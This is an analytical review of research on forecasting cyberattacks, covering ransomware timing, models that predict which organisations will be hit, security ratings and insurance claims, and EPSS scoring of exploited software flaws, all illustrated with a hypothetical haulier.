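The researchers had first tried a Hawkes process. It fitted well when they counted alerts in intervals of one or two minutes, but the evidence that alerts triggered one another faded as they lengthened the intervals towards 15 minutes. Over longer periods the alert rate mostly rose and fell gradually.

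### Three years ahead

*A holistic and proactive approach to forecasting cyber threats* (Almahmoud, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) forecasts the monthly number of attacks of each of 42 types for the next 36 months. It counts incidents in Hackmageddon, a public list of about 15,000 major attacks since 2011. It also tries adding the number of research papers mentioning each type of attack, tweets about wars, and public holidays as inputs.

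The researchers report an average error of 0.25, where 0 is perfect. Forecasting 100 attacks in a month that has 60 would give that error. For each type of attack, they tried 60 random combinations of settings and kept the one that best forecast the last 36 months of data. They reported the errors on those same 36 months, which probably makes the models look more accurate than they are.

Almahmoud, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Cyber Threats and Pertinent Mitigation Technologies*, kept the test months separate. Their baseline was a flat line at each series' average over the test months, which is stricter than any flat line a forecaster could really use, because nobody knows that average in advance. The best model's error was 78% of the baseline's. The error for ARIMA, the history-only method from the CAUSE tests, was 87%, and the errors for two popular kinds of neural network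 were above 130%.

The 22% figure covers forecasts of attacks and of how many research papers would mention each of 98 security technologies, so it doesn't show how well the model forecast attacks alone. An error 22% below such a strict baseline would be a respectable result if it held for attacks. The figure is also for the best of five versions that the researchers compared on the test months, which had room for only about one complete three-year forecast.

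Khalifa University, with which one of the researchers is affiliated, reports in *Strategic AI predicts cyberattacks long before the strike* that the forecasts of attack volumes were within 10% of what happened. The published error tables don't support that.

The 2023 forecasts ran to March 2025 and the later ones to December 2025, so researchers could now score them against newer counts. They could check, for example, the forecast that cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, would keep declining until 2025.

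Almahmoud and colleagues also used their forecasts to recommend investing in technologies that they expected to attract few research papers relative to the number of attacks the technologies are meant to stop. But this measures how much academics write about a technology, and a well-established defence may work well without attracting new papers.

Long forecasts are also difficult because the groups behind the attacks can reorganise within months. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, analysed leaked chats from Conti, a large criminal group that used ransomware. The chats cover 20 months, with a gap of about ten weeks, and fall into four phases. The pattern of who wrote to whom was much more similar between fortnights in the same phase (an average correlation of 0.43) than between fortnights in different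 phases (0.09). The number of messages fell from 789 a day in the first phase to 122 in the last, partly because members were moving to a server that the leak doesn't cover. Changes in the chats don't necessarily mean changes in attacks, but a forecaster who assumed in mid-2020 that Conti would work the same way for three years would have been wrong within three months.

### When ransomware strikes

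Attackers' routines offer another way to forecast timing. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' annual report on attacks it has investigated, covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside the victim's business hours, which Sophos defines as 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday.

The figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because about 70% of the week falls outside those hours. If attackers ignored the clock, 70% of ransomware would still strike then. Sophos also reports that the out-of-hours launches were spread almost evenly over the seven days, which allows a rough estimate of the risk in each part of the week:

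| Part of the week | Hours | Share of ransomware | Share per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday, 8am to 6pm | 50 | 12% | 0.24% |
| Monday to Friday, other hours | 70 | 63% | 0.90% |
| Saturday and Sunday | 48 | 25% | 0.52% |

An hour on a weekday evening or night was nearly four times as risky as an hour in the working day, and riskier than the average weekend hour. The weekend average includes daytime, so weekend nights may be as risky as weekday nights. Data theft was less concentrated, with 79% of it happening outside business hours. Of 321 attacks since 2023 with a known starting time, 37% began between 11pm and 3am, more than twice the share expected if attacks were spread evenly over the day.

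Attackers may choose the night because fewer people are watching, but time zones could also explain some of the pattern. In winter, 11pm to 3am in New York is 7am to 11am in Moscow, which overlaps with normal working hours. Sophos gives only the victims' local time and doesn't separate the cases by country, so its figures can't show how much time zones matter. Daytime attacks may also fail more often, because staff notice the intruder before he can launch the ransomware. If so, the 88% partly reflects when attacks succeed, not just when attackers try.

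The evidence on holidays is weaker. Sophos says on another page that attackers often strike during major holidays, but it cites the same 88%, which doesn't separate holidays from ordinary nights. In the 2023 study by Almahmoud and colleagues, adding public holidays gave the best forecasts for 17% of the attack types. The study compared five sets of data, so each would come first about 20% of the time by chance.

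### When victims notice

Victims in the Sophos cases took a median of three days to detect an attack. Intruders typically stole data about 79 hours after getting in, less than two hours before anyone noticed. An intruder with that timing who entered Calder's network at 11pm on a Friday would take the data at about 6am on Tuesday, and staff would discover him at about 8am, as they arrived for work.

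If Calder's log records only the time of discovery, the attack counts as a Tuesday morning event. A model trained on many such records would reflect when Calder's staff are at work, and might wrongly suggest that nights are safe. Weekly totals reduce this problem but don't remove it. If attacks started evenly through the week and were each discovered exactly three days later, about 43% would be counted in the following week's total.

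The delay before an attack is discovered also depends on the victim. The median was two days among customers whose networks Sophos monitored continuously and five days among those who called in its emergency team. If a company improves its monitoring, the attacks in its log will have earlier dates even if the attackers' routine stays the same. A manager can use a forecast of discoveries to plan the investigators' workload, but deciding when to guard the network requires a forecast of when attackers act.

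### What a defender can do with a total

Of the three horizons, one week has the best evidence that forecasts beat a simple average, though last week's count alone gives much of that advantage. It is unknown whether the 30-minute forecasts add anything to the current alert rate, or whether the three-year forecasts beat a flat line for attacks alone.

A forecast of the weekly total is mainly useful for staffing. Suppose each of the military security team's cases takes four hours to investigate. An average week's 25 cases would then take 100 hours, or two and a half analysts working full time. The autoregressive model was off by an average of 8.7 cases, or about 35 hours of work, which is nearly one analyst's week and could be covered by overtime. In the most intense bursts it was off by an average of about 150 hours, so the manager would also need a way to call in four extra people at short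 notice.

Running short of analysts may be far worse than having one too many, so it makes sense to plan for the upper end of the forecast's range. Bakdash and colleagues also warn against turning a forecast into a quota. Analysts who are expected to find 25 cases may report doubtful ones to reach that number, and those reports would distort the next forecast.

A team that plans its shifts only by the number of alerts could leave itself exposed at night. Gurjar and Camp plotted a day of data in which alerts at the university were low at night, when ransomware launches are most common. A small company such as Calder can't forecast the night it will be attacked, but it can pay someone to answer urgent alarms overnight, or let its software disconnect a suspicious computer without a person's approval.

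A forecast of total incidents across the economy is of little use to a single firm. If a forecaster correctly predicts 20% more incidents next month, a company that had a 0.5% chance of one now has a 0.6% chance, which is hardly a reason to change its plans. An insurer with 10,000 such clients can expect about 60 incidents instead of 50, and it can set aside more money for claims without knowing which clients will make them.

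## Can we forecast which organisations will be attacked?

An insurer that expects 50 of its 10,000 clients to have an incident next month would like to know which 50. It can't inspect every client's computers, but it can look at what anyone can see of them over the internet and at press coverage of each client.

### Signs of a badly run network

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested the idea that an organisation that neglects the visible parts of its network probably neglects the rest too. They measured five signs of poor management. One was the share of its website security certificates that browsers don't trust (a certificate proves that a site is what it claims to be). Another was how many of its servers would look up internet addresses for anyone, a fault that attackers use to flood other people's networks with traffic. These faults don't necessarily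 give an intruder a way in, but they suggest that nobody is checking the network for problems.

The researchers also searched 11 public blacklists, every day for 60 days, for computers in each organisation's network that had sent spam, hosted fraudulent pages or scanned other networks. Such behaviour often means somebody else already controls the computer. From the daily counts they calculated how long periods of this activity lasted and how often they came back, which indicates how quickly the staff clean up. With the size of the network, this made 258 measures for each organisation.

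The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell victims from other organisations. They took the victims from three public collections, with more than 1,000 incidents between August 2013 and December 2014, and picked the other organisations at random from the registries of internet addresses. They trained the program on roughly the first half of the incidents and tested it on the later ones.

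The model caught 90% of the victims with a false positive rate of 10%, and a stricter setting caught 88% with a false positive rate of 4%. If 0.5% of organisations have an incident in a month, as in the earlier example, about 4% of the organisations flagged at the first setting would have one, and about 10% at the stricter setting. Forecasts for the next 12 months were about as good as forecasts for one month. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's habits change more slowly than the threats it faces, which would explain why old measurements stay useful.

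However, the comparison was probably too easy. The registries list about 2.9 million separately owned networks, many of them small and obscure, while a victim had to be prominent enough for somebody to write about the attack. The program may have partly learned to recognise organisations that get written about.

It also works poorly for organisations that don't run their own networks. When hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the site was hosted by a company called Linode, so the researchers had to use Linode's whole network to represent the city. Calder Freight's booking site could easily be hosted the same way, and its score would then reflect thousands of other people's websites.

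### The same method on ten times as many incidents

Nearly a decade later, Fesenko and colleagues rebuilt this method with more than ten times as many incidents. At least four of the original blacklists had closed, so they used an archive that combines 157 blacklists. They also needed software to match organisations with networks, which Liu and colleagues had done by hand. In a sample of 148 matches, 133 (90%) were right. The mistakes included matching the Belarusian police with the police of Bangladesh.

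The rebuilt method had an AUC of 0.744 for predicting incidents within 30 days, and replacing its random forest with a neural network raised this to 0.775. The 2015 model had 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, so its AUC should have been much higher, at least 0.90.

Some of the drop probably comes from the harder comparison group, for which Fesenko and colleagues favoured organisations with names like those of victims. Without this matching, a simple program using only names reached an AUC of 0.815. It associated "hospital" and "university" with victims and "Beijing" and "computer" with non-victims, largely because of which organisations get attacked or reported and which appear in the registries.

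But the matching errors and ten years of change in how attackers get in may also have lowered the score. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so it isn't clear how well the 2015 model would have done against a harder comparison group at the time.

### Adding the news

Network measurements show how easy an organisation might be to attack, but not whether anybody wants to. Liu and colleagues said their method was not meant for attacks with political motives, such as the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Fesenko and colleagues tried to account for motive by using a language model to analyse the news.

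The researchers collected English-language news articles from 2016 onwards, up to 2.5 million a month, and transcribed more than 30,000 podcast episodes. Software converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and filed it by month.

Suppose the system is forecasting on 1 March whether Calder will have an incident within 30 days. It searches the archive with six questions. The first is whether Calder and similar companies are at risk of cyberattacks. The others cover politics and the economy in Calder's country, new regulations, controversies or changes of leadership at Calder, conflicts between its country and others, and recent publicity. For each question, the system retrieves the five most relevant passages from the previous nine months, up to 30 in total.

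The passages then go to LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. The researchers chose it partly because its training data ended before the incidents they would test it on, so it could not have memorised them. They use the 4,096 numbers with which one of its inner layers represents the passages, rather than any text it might write. A second, much smaller neural network turns these numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers train only this second network on past victims and non-victims.

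The combined version adds two inputs. One is a short description of the mood in Calder's country, based on the news-monitoring project GDELT, for example that media attention to the country is unusually high and rising. The other is the set of network measurements, which goes straight into the small network. That network learns how much weight to give each source.

The researchers trained the models only on cases from before each test date and tested them on incidents in 2024 and 2025. The table also gives an estimate of how many of the insurer's 50 victims would be among the 2,000 clients (20% of the total) that each model ranked as most at risk. Picking 2,000 clients at random would catch 10 on average.

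| Information used | AUC, 30 days | AUC, one year | Victims among the riskiest 2,000 (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 2015 method | 0.744 | not given | 27 |
| Network, neural network | 0.775 | 0.773 | 29 |
| News and podcasts | 0.714 | not given | 24 |
| News, podcasts and GDELT | 0.721 | 0.702 | 25 |
| All of these | 0.813 | 0.786 | 33 |

(The last column assumes that the scores of victims and non-victims follow bell curves of equal width.)

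The news-reading model did slightly worse than the network measurements, and the improvement from GDELT was small enough to be due to chance. Combining everything gave a clearer gain over the network measurements alone for the 30-day forecasts. For the one-year forecasts, the gain was only 0.013.

The combined model would give the insurer good reason to charge the riskiest 2,000 clients more, since about 1.7% of them would have an incident in the month, compared with 0.2% of the other 8,000. But each client in the riskier group would still have about a 98% chance of getting through the month without an incident.

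### Motive and opportunity

The news-only model caught a larger share of the incidents caused by states and hacktivists than of those caused by criminals. It also did better on sabotage and protest than on attacks for money. Fesenko and colleagues think this is because political attackers respond to events that the press reports, while criminals are more opportunistic. A hacktivist who attacks a ministry over a war usually has a public grievance, but news coverage wouldn't reveal that somebody had sold a criminal the dispatcher's password he used to attack Calder.

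This is plausible, but the model may simply have learned that organisations are attacked more often when their country is in the news. In Ukraine, the monthly number of recorded incidents had a correlation of 0.62 with the amount of media coverage of the country, and in Russia the figure was 0.56. A model could therefore predict many political attacks by giving every Ukrainian organisation a high score during the war, but that wouldn't show whether one Ukrainian ministry was in more danger than another. To test whether the model can distinguish between such organisations, researchers would have to compare victims only with non-victims from the same country and month.

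The results of removing each of the six questions in turn also cast some doubt on the political explanation. AUC fell most, by about 0.04, without either the question about cyber risk or the one about new regulations. The question about international conflicts mattered less. The model may therefore have gained more from information about cyberattacks on similar organisations than from information about conflicts between countries.

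If opportunity matters most in crime for profit, the network measurements should be best at predicting criminals' victims. This remains untested, because Fesenko and colleagues broke down only the news model's results by type of attacker. The gap matters because criminals carried out about three quarters of the attacks in the Maryland database, which supplied the incidents, and news helps least in predicting their attacks.

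### How far to trust the combined score

Victims made up 42% of the sample (7,120 of 16,954 records), so the risk score is not an organisation's actual probability of an incident. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on the sample, half of the organisations with a score of 0.5 would be victims. In a population where 0.5% have an incident each month, the same score would mean a monthly risk of about 0.7%.

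Another problem is that at least three of the four signs of poor management came from measurements in December 2024, although the test incidents ran from 2024 into 2025. For an attack in March 2024, the model therefore used data collected nine months later, so it wasn't forecasting the attack. If the victim had repaired its certificates by then, it would look safer than it was before the attack. If its network was still in disarray, the attack would look easier to foresee than it was. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using measurements from before the first incident in their data.

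This problem doesn't affect the blacklist records, which have daily dates, or the news-only results, which don't use the network data. The two best 30-day scores, 0.775 and 0.813, depend on the late measurements. Testing only on incidents from January 2025 onwards would show how much difference this made.

Wrong incident dates are a bigger problem for the news model, because its input may include reports of the attack it is supposed to predict. About 8% of the dates that the researchers checked by hand were still wrong after their corrections. In a rough worst case, leaked reports would have put 8% of the victims at the very top of the combined ranking. Since the AUC is the average share of non-victims that each victim outranks, the AUC for the other victims would then be about 0.80, and the news would have added about 0.02 to the network score instead of 0.04. Because the audit was so small,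 the true share of wrong dates could be as high as 20%, in which case leaks could account for the whole gain.

The news model contributes less over a year, as we would expect if leaks were helping it, since a wrong date matters less when the window is long. But news also becomes less useful as it ages, which would have the same effect. The model's AUC peaked in 2025, when the Maryland database had begun to record the date of an attack separately from the date of publication. Leaks should have been rarer by then, which is some evidence against them as the main explanation, although the database's method of finding incidents also changed that year.

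Hackers who knew about the system could try to mislead it by planting false stories. Limiting its sources to the 10,000 most popular websites would make this harder, and doing so lowered the news model's AUC only from 0.714 to 0.696.

### How ransomware groups choose their victims

Many ransomware groups run websites where they name victims to pressure them into paying, and these posts are evidence of whom the groups choose. In *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, Müller and Yannikos (2026) combined two collections of these posts to get 27,629 posts by 325 groups. The 15 busiest groups accounted for more than half of the posts.

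Of the victims whose country the researchers could identify, 43.6% were American, although the United States produces 25.9% of the world's output. For each dollar of output, American organisations therefore appeared among these victims about 2.2 times as often as those elsewhere. Canada, Britain and Australia were also overrepresented, while China, Japan and Russia were underrepresented. The researchers suggest that attackers may prefer victims whose language they know.

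Industrial companies, a category that normally includes hauliers such as Calder, made up 38% of the victims whose sector was known, but about 23% of the American economy. This comparison is less reliable because the victims came from around the world, and a sector's output doesn't show how many companies it contains. Müller and Yannikos also identified many victims' sectors from words in their names, which overrepresents sectors whose companies have descriptive names. The groups' posts leave out many victims who paid quickly, and some of their claims are false.

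These differences don't prove that attackers picked their victims by country or industry. Sophos' *Eeny Meeny Miny Moe* (2026) argues that most groups start with whatever access they can get, such as stolen passwords, infected computers or unrepaired flaws in systems on the internet, and choose among victims only afterwards, if at all. Some inexperienced attackers don't fully know whose network they are in until they have stolen the data and launched the ransomware.

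Banks are Sophos' main example. They are rich and outages do them serious harm, so a group that chose its victims by their ability to pay should attack them often, yet Sophos sees few banks among the victims. It credits regulation, which forces all banks to spend on security. A manufacturer, by contrast, may have to charge higher prices if it spends more on security than its rivals. The low number of bank victims could also mean that groups attack banks and fail, which would still make defences more important than motive.

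According to Sophos, it is easier to predict whom these groups will avoid than whom they will attack. Many Russian and Eastern European groups leave Russia and its allies alone so as not to attract the attention of their own police. This would help explain why Russian organisations seldom appear on the leak sites.

Some attackers do choose specific organisations. Scattered Spider, a loose collection of mostly young English speakers, picks some of its victims and phones their help desks to get passwords reset. States that use ransomware for sabotage or to hide spying also pick their targets.

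Kashchuk, Moore and Gandal (2026) found more evidence of selection in *How do Ransomware Groups Choose their Targets?* They matched 5,190 ransomware incidents by 151 groups with records of the software each victim used. Some business software was associated with a higher risk of ransomware, often more strongly if it had many known vulnerabilities. Leaked chats show that some leading groups looked up companies' software and revenue before choosing targets. Other groups' victims resembled ransomware victims in general.

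This is compatible with most of what Sophos found. A group can list the companies that use a vulnerable program and then attack the richest ones first. Calder's software would put it on the list, and its revenue would determine how soon it was attacked. A forecast would need both facts, and outsiders can find them more easily than a group's mood or plans.

Some researchers also try to forecast which group will attack a given company. A model in *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data* (2025) scores how closely a company resembles a group's past victims and takes into account how active the group is. For one American car-industry manufacturer with 5,000 employees, it gave the group Phobos a very high score and the group Rhysida a low one. Such scores are most useful when groups have stable preferences, but many groups rent their software to freelance attackers,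 called affiliates, who move between groups in search of better terms. A group's past victims may therefore reflect the choices of affiliates who have since left, which would make them a weaker guide to its next attacks.

The low base rate of attacks also makes it hard to forecast which companies will be hit. Meurs et al. (2025) linked police reports, the records of companies that help victims recover, and leak sites to estimate how often ransomware strikes Dutch companies. They put the risk at 1.3% a year for large companies and 0.6% for medium-sized ones. Even if working in a risky industry doubled a large company's risk, the company would still avoid an attack in about 97 years out of 100.

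### Do security ratings predict insurance claims?

Companies such as BitSight scan organisations from outside, much as Liu and colleagues did, and sell the resulting ratings to insurers and to firms checking their suppliers. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used 3.2 billion BitSight measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations to show that outside measurements could be used to compare the quality of their security. Jacobs worked at BitSight. A rating could describe a company's security fairly and still be a poor forecast, so the better test is to compare ratings with what later happens to the companies.

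In 2024 Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, compared clients' security when they were assessed for insurance with the claims that followed, as Pocock and Poynter describe in *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers*. The order matters because a scan made after a claim might pick up the damage or the repairs. The data covered 62,000 organisations in 67 countries, according to Araullo's *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims*. Organisations with weak scores had more claims, and combining the scans with basic facts about each company could cut an insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, by up to 16.4%.

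If that cut is proportional, an insurer that pays out $60 million on $100 million of premiums would save about $10 million at best. It could do this by refusing to cover the riskiest organisations, but the incidents would still happen and somebody else would pay for them. Gallagher Re sells advice to insurers, so it isn't disinterested, though it has less at stake in the ratings than BitSight does.

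An earlier Gallagher Re study found that scans were particularly good at identifying the worst 20% of risks, according to Captive International's *Gallagher Re unveils new cyber white paper*. This is what we would expect from a measure of neglect. Untrusted certificates and unpatched software are good signs that a company is careless, but two companies with neither may differ greatly in ways a scan can't see, such as how their staff handle a phone call from a stranger.

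Two other studies had similar results. University researchers Sung Choi and Eric Johnson studied the BitSight ratings of 594 hospitals and found that those with low ratings were more likely to have a data breach, according to Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings*. Such studies have to account for size, because a large hospital has more computers in which to find faults and more records to lose. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) reports that the insurance broker Marsh McLennan found that BitSight's overall rating and 13 of its detailed measures were correlated with incidents. Marsh chose its own method, but BitSight released the results.

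*Avoiding Ransomware*, the rating firm Black Kite's study of its own product, reports that 41% of the companies the firm scored above 0.8 for ransomware risk were attacked between April 2025 and March 2026, compared with 0.14% of those scored below 0.2. The comparison is a forecast only if Black Kite fixed each score before the attack, since stolen passwords and other traces of a break-in can raise a company's score. A buyer would also need to know what share of all victims scored above 0.8, because a score can correctly identify a few companies at high risk and still miss most attacks.

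Counts of victims can also mislead a rating firm's customers. Black Kite's *Who Gets Hit* found that 73% of 13,336 ransomware incidents struck companies with revenues between $10 million and $1 billion. That share depends on how many such companies there are, so it doesn't show that they run the highest risk. The count also excludes victims whose revenue Black Kite couldn't verify, probably including many small firms. Most of the attempts that Sophos sees on its own customers are against small organisations.

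A correlation that holds up in claims data can still be a bad guide to what a company should do. In the 2024 Gallagher Re study, companies that used a particular email security service were more likely to make a claim, according to Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights*. Gallagher Re suspected that some customers had set the service up badly or that their other defences were failing. An insurer can charge those customers more without knowing the reason. But if Calder used the service and cancelled it to get a cheaper policy, it might let more malicious emails through.

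## Can we forecast which software flaws hackers will use?

Calder Freight can't change its country or revenue. It can repair its software, but never all at once. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 12,087 new flaws published in the first 21 days of November 2026, about half as many as in the whole of 2022. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies in which the typical company repaired 15.5% of its open flaws in a month.

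Attackers ignore most flaws. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors used by Jacobs and colleagues recorded attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%.

A flaw's severity doesn't show whether it is among the minority that attackers use. CVSS, the standard severity score, rates from 0 to 10 how easy a flaw is to use and how much damage it could do. About half of the flaws in Epoch AI's November count were rated "high" or "critical". This is why EPSS, the free system that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, is probably the most widely used forecast of what attackers will do. Many security products include its scores.

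### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into an attack, takes time and skill to write, so attackers who target large numbers of ordinary computers won't adopt a new one while the old one still makes money. Security standards, by contrast, often assume that attackers will eventually use any flaw they can.

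Suppose a hacker has an exploit for a flaw present on 400,000 computers. As owners install the repair, the number still exposed after *t* years falls:

exposed computers = 400,000 × e^(−λ*t*)

Here λ is the speed of repair. If owners have repaired 90% of the computers after six months, λ is about 4.6, and the hacker can still attack 126,000 computers after three months and 40,000 after six. At some point it pays to invest in a second exploit. The model gives the best time to do so:

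*T* = (1/δ) × ln[*C*/*r* − (δ/(λ + δ)) × *M*]

*C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the income per exposed computer, *M* the number of computers that the new exploit would add, and δ the rate at which the hacker discounts future income. A higher cost lengthens the wait, and more new computers shorten it. If the second flaw is in the same version of the same program, *M* is zero and the hacker has little reason to exploit it. The formula assumes that old exploits cost almost nothing to maintain and that the hacker looks only one exploit ahead. It also depends on new exploits being expensive, and AI systems that write exploits could make them cheaper.

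Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from the security company Symantec covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. They paired successive attacks on similar computers. In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. For browser plug-ins, attacks that moved to a different flaw in the same version were the rarest, as the model predicts, but the results for server software were mixed. A second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days.

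That figure probably overstates how long hackers stick with an exploit. Symantec could record only attacks that its software recognised, which skews the data towards old ones, and self-spreading programs go on attacking the same flaw for years without anyone choosing to continue. The researchers collected the data in 2013. The model also leaves out spies and others who choose a particular victim and may be willing to pay for a new exploit.

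Even so, the general pattern is useful for forecasting. The flaws that attackers used last month are the most likely to be used next month, and most new flaws will stay unused.

### How EPSS works

Each day, EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will try to use each published flaw in the next 30 days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted computer doesn't have the flaw.

The records of past attempts came from four organisations with sensors around the world: Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise. For the third version, Jacobs and colleagues collected 6.4 million records, each showing an attempt to use a particular flaw on a particular day. They described each flaw with 1,477 inputs, such as its age, the company that made the software, the words in its public description and the parts of its CVSS score. Other inputs showed whether anyone had published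 an exploit and how many tweets had mentioned the flaw in the last 7, 30 and 90 days.

The model consists of decision trees built one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on data from November 2021 to October 2022, gave it the data on every flaw as of 1 December 2022, and compared its probabilities with the attacks recorded over the next 30 days.

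Published exploit code contributed most to the scores. That fits the work-averse attacker model, since a hacker who can download an exploit doesn't have to write one.

FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores, and a company called Empirical Security now trains the model. There have been five versions:

| Version | Published | Main change | Precision-recall area |
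|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 inputs; forecast covers a flaw's first year | 0.300 |
| 2 | Early 2022 | 1,164 inputs; forecast covers the next 30 days | 0.429 |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs and more attack records | 0.779 |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack records now include malicious software | 0.514 |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better exploit data and calibration | 0.633 |

The first three scores are for December 2022 and the last two for May 2026. Version 5, the current one, therefore beat version 4 by 23% on the same data, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. (The company doesn't name its measure, but the description fits the precision-recall area.)

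Version 5 scored lower than version 3 but isn't necessarily worse, because the tests differed. Random guessing would have scored about 0.04 in the earlier test and 0.025 in the later one, so the later test was harder. The attack records had also changed. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, version 3 did become slightly less accurate over two years, which is a mild case of concept drift.

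### Choosing a threshold

EPSS research uses "coverage" for recall, the share of exploited flaws that a rule tells a company to repair, and "efficiency" for precision, the share of recommended repairs that go to exploited flaws. A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that the rule tells the company to repair.

In December 2022, attackers tried to use about 7,800 flaws. Here is how several rules would have done (some figures are worked out from the published percentages):

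| Rule: repair every flaw that... | Flaws to repair | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a CVSS score of 7 or more | 110,000 | 82% | 6% |
| has an EPSS score of 0.088 or more | 14,000 | 82% | 46% |
| has an EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 6,700 | 68% | 79% |
| is in Metasploit, a public kit of exploits | 1,900 | 15% | 61% |
| is on the US government's list of exploited flaws | 900 | 6% | 53% |

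Suppose Calder's systems have 500 published flaws that are typical of all flaws. Hackers will attack about 20 of them somewhere in the world this month. Under the CVSS rule, the technicians would have to repair 290 flaws to fix about 17 of those 20, which is more work than they can do in a month. Under the EPSS rule with a threshold of 0.088, they would fix the same number by repairing 37, which they can do.

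The best threshold depends on how many repairs Calder can make. If it can manage only 17 or 18, it can raise the threshold to 0.36 and catch about 14 of the 20.

A threshold can also become outdated. When EPSS's makers added malicious software to the attack records for version 4, the number of flaws above a given score changed, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage*. A company that chose 0.088 in 2023 should check how much work that threshold now requires.

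*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) combines the scores. Under its rule, a flaw is urgent if it has a CVSS score of at least 7 and is either on the US government's list or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. Across 28,377 flaws published over 13 months, the rule covered 85.6% of those that security companies had reported as exploited, and it cut the urgent work by about 95%. But the study took the scores and the list from a single date, by which time attackers had probably already used some of the flaws. The result shows that the rule sorts flaws well, but is weaker evidence that it would have given a warning in time.

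### Did EPSS give warning of known attacks?

Since November 2021, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has kept a public list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which federal agencies must fix by a deadline. We can test forecasts against this list, because a good one should have given these flaws high scores before CISA listed them.

EPSS does badly on that test. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, took all 1,226 flaws then in KEV and looked up their EPSS scores at the start of each month before CISA listed them. Only 244 (19.9%) reached 0.5 in any of those months, and 275 (22.4%) had no score at all. *FORGE* (2026) cites two other studies that also found low or missing scores when flaws entered the list.

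The researchers conclude that EPSS is unreliable on its own, but their test is harsher than it looks. If attackers use five of every 100 flaws that EPSS scores at 5%, its forecasts for those flaws are well calibrated, yet the test would count those five as failures. EPSS users also don't have to wait for a score of 0.5 before acting, since the rules in the table use thresholds of 0.088 and 0.36.

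Scores are missing partly because they were read only once a month, on the first. A flaw published on 3 March and added to KEV on 20 March would have no reading before its listing. EPSS also can't score a flaw before it is published, even if attackers are already using it.

The test also mostly covers the two older, weaker versions. KEV already had 866 entries at the end of 2022, before version 3 appeared, so about 70% of the flaws in the study had scores only from those versions.

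Koscinski and colleagues also compared EPSS with three other systems on 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Thirteen of the 600 were in KEV. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of at least 7, but it scored more than half of all 600 flaws that high, so we would expect it to catch most of the 13. That was also too many high scores to show the technicians where to start. EPSS gave nine of the 13 less than 0.1, left three unscored and gave only one a high score. It put only four of the 600 flaws in its top three groups, too few to be much help with the 13 in KEV.

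### A fairer contest

A fair comparison gives each system the same number of picks and only the information available when it makes them. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) made such a comparison in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after the flaw was published and removed flaws that were already in KEV. They then took each system's top 5% and counted how many of those flaws entered KEV over the next 180 days.

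| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Picks for each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from random picks | 2 | 0.6 |

For the 2025 flaws, EPSS did eight times as well as chance and clearly better than CVSS. The CVSS result depended heavily on luck, because 3,743 flaws tied at a score of 9.8 for the last 1,678 places, which the researchers filled in order of publication. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught nine, well below the 16 that EPSS caught.

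For the flaws of early 2026, CVSS came out one ahead of EPSS, but that difference means nothing with only 11 events and the same problem of ties. Breaking the ties differently could have given CVSS a count anywhere from one to five. All the EPSS scores came from version 4, so the study doesn't show how version 5 would do.

Both systems missed more than half of the flaws in each period. Even in 2025, only 16 (0.8%) of the 1,919 flaws that EPSS picked entered KEV.

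The researchers removed flaws that were already in KEV when this contest began, 30 days after publication. Of the 2025 flaws, 70 were in KEV within a week and 92 within 30 days. Only 40 more joined in the next 180 days. So about 70% of the flaws listed in the first seven months were listed in the first 30 days, and a company that waits a month for better evidence will often be too late.

### Flaws in industrial equipment

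EPSS may be a poorer guide for companies that run factories or power grids. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring systems on a model of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. The systems differed strongly on which flaws mattered, and EPSS gave very low scores to flaws in industrial devices.

The researchers' explanation is that criminals can't easily make money from such devices. But Jacobs and colleagues say their partners' sensors mostly monitor equipment facing the public internet and are less suited to industrial systems, so we can't tell from a low score alone whether few attackers are interested or nobody is in a position to see them.

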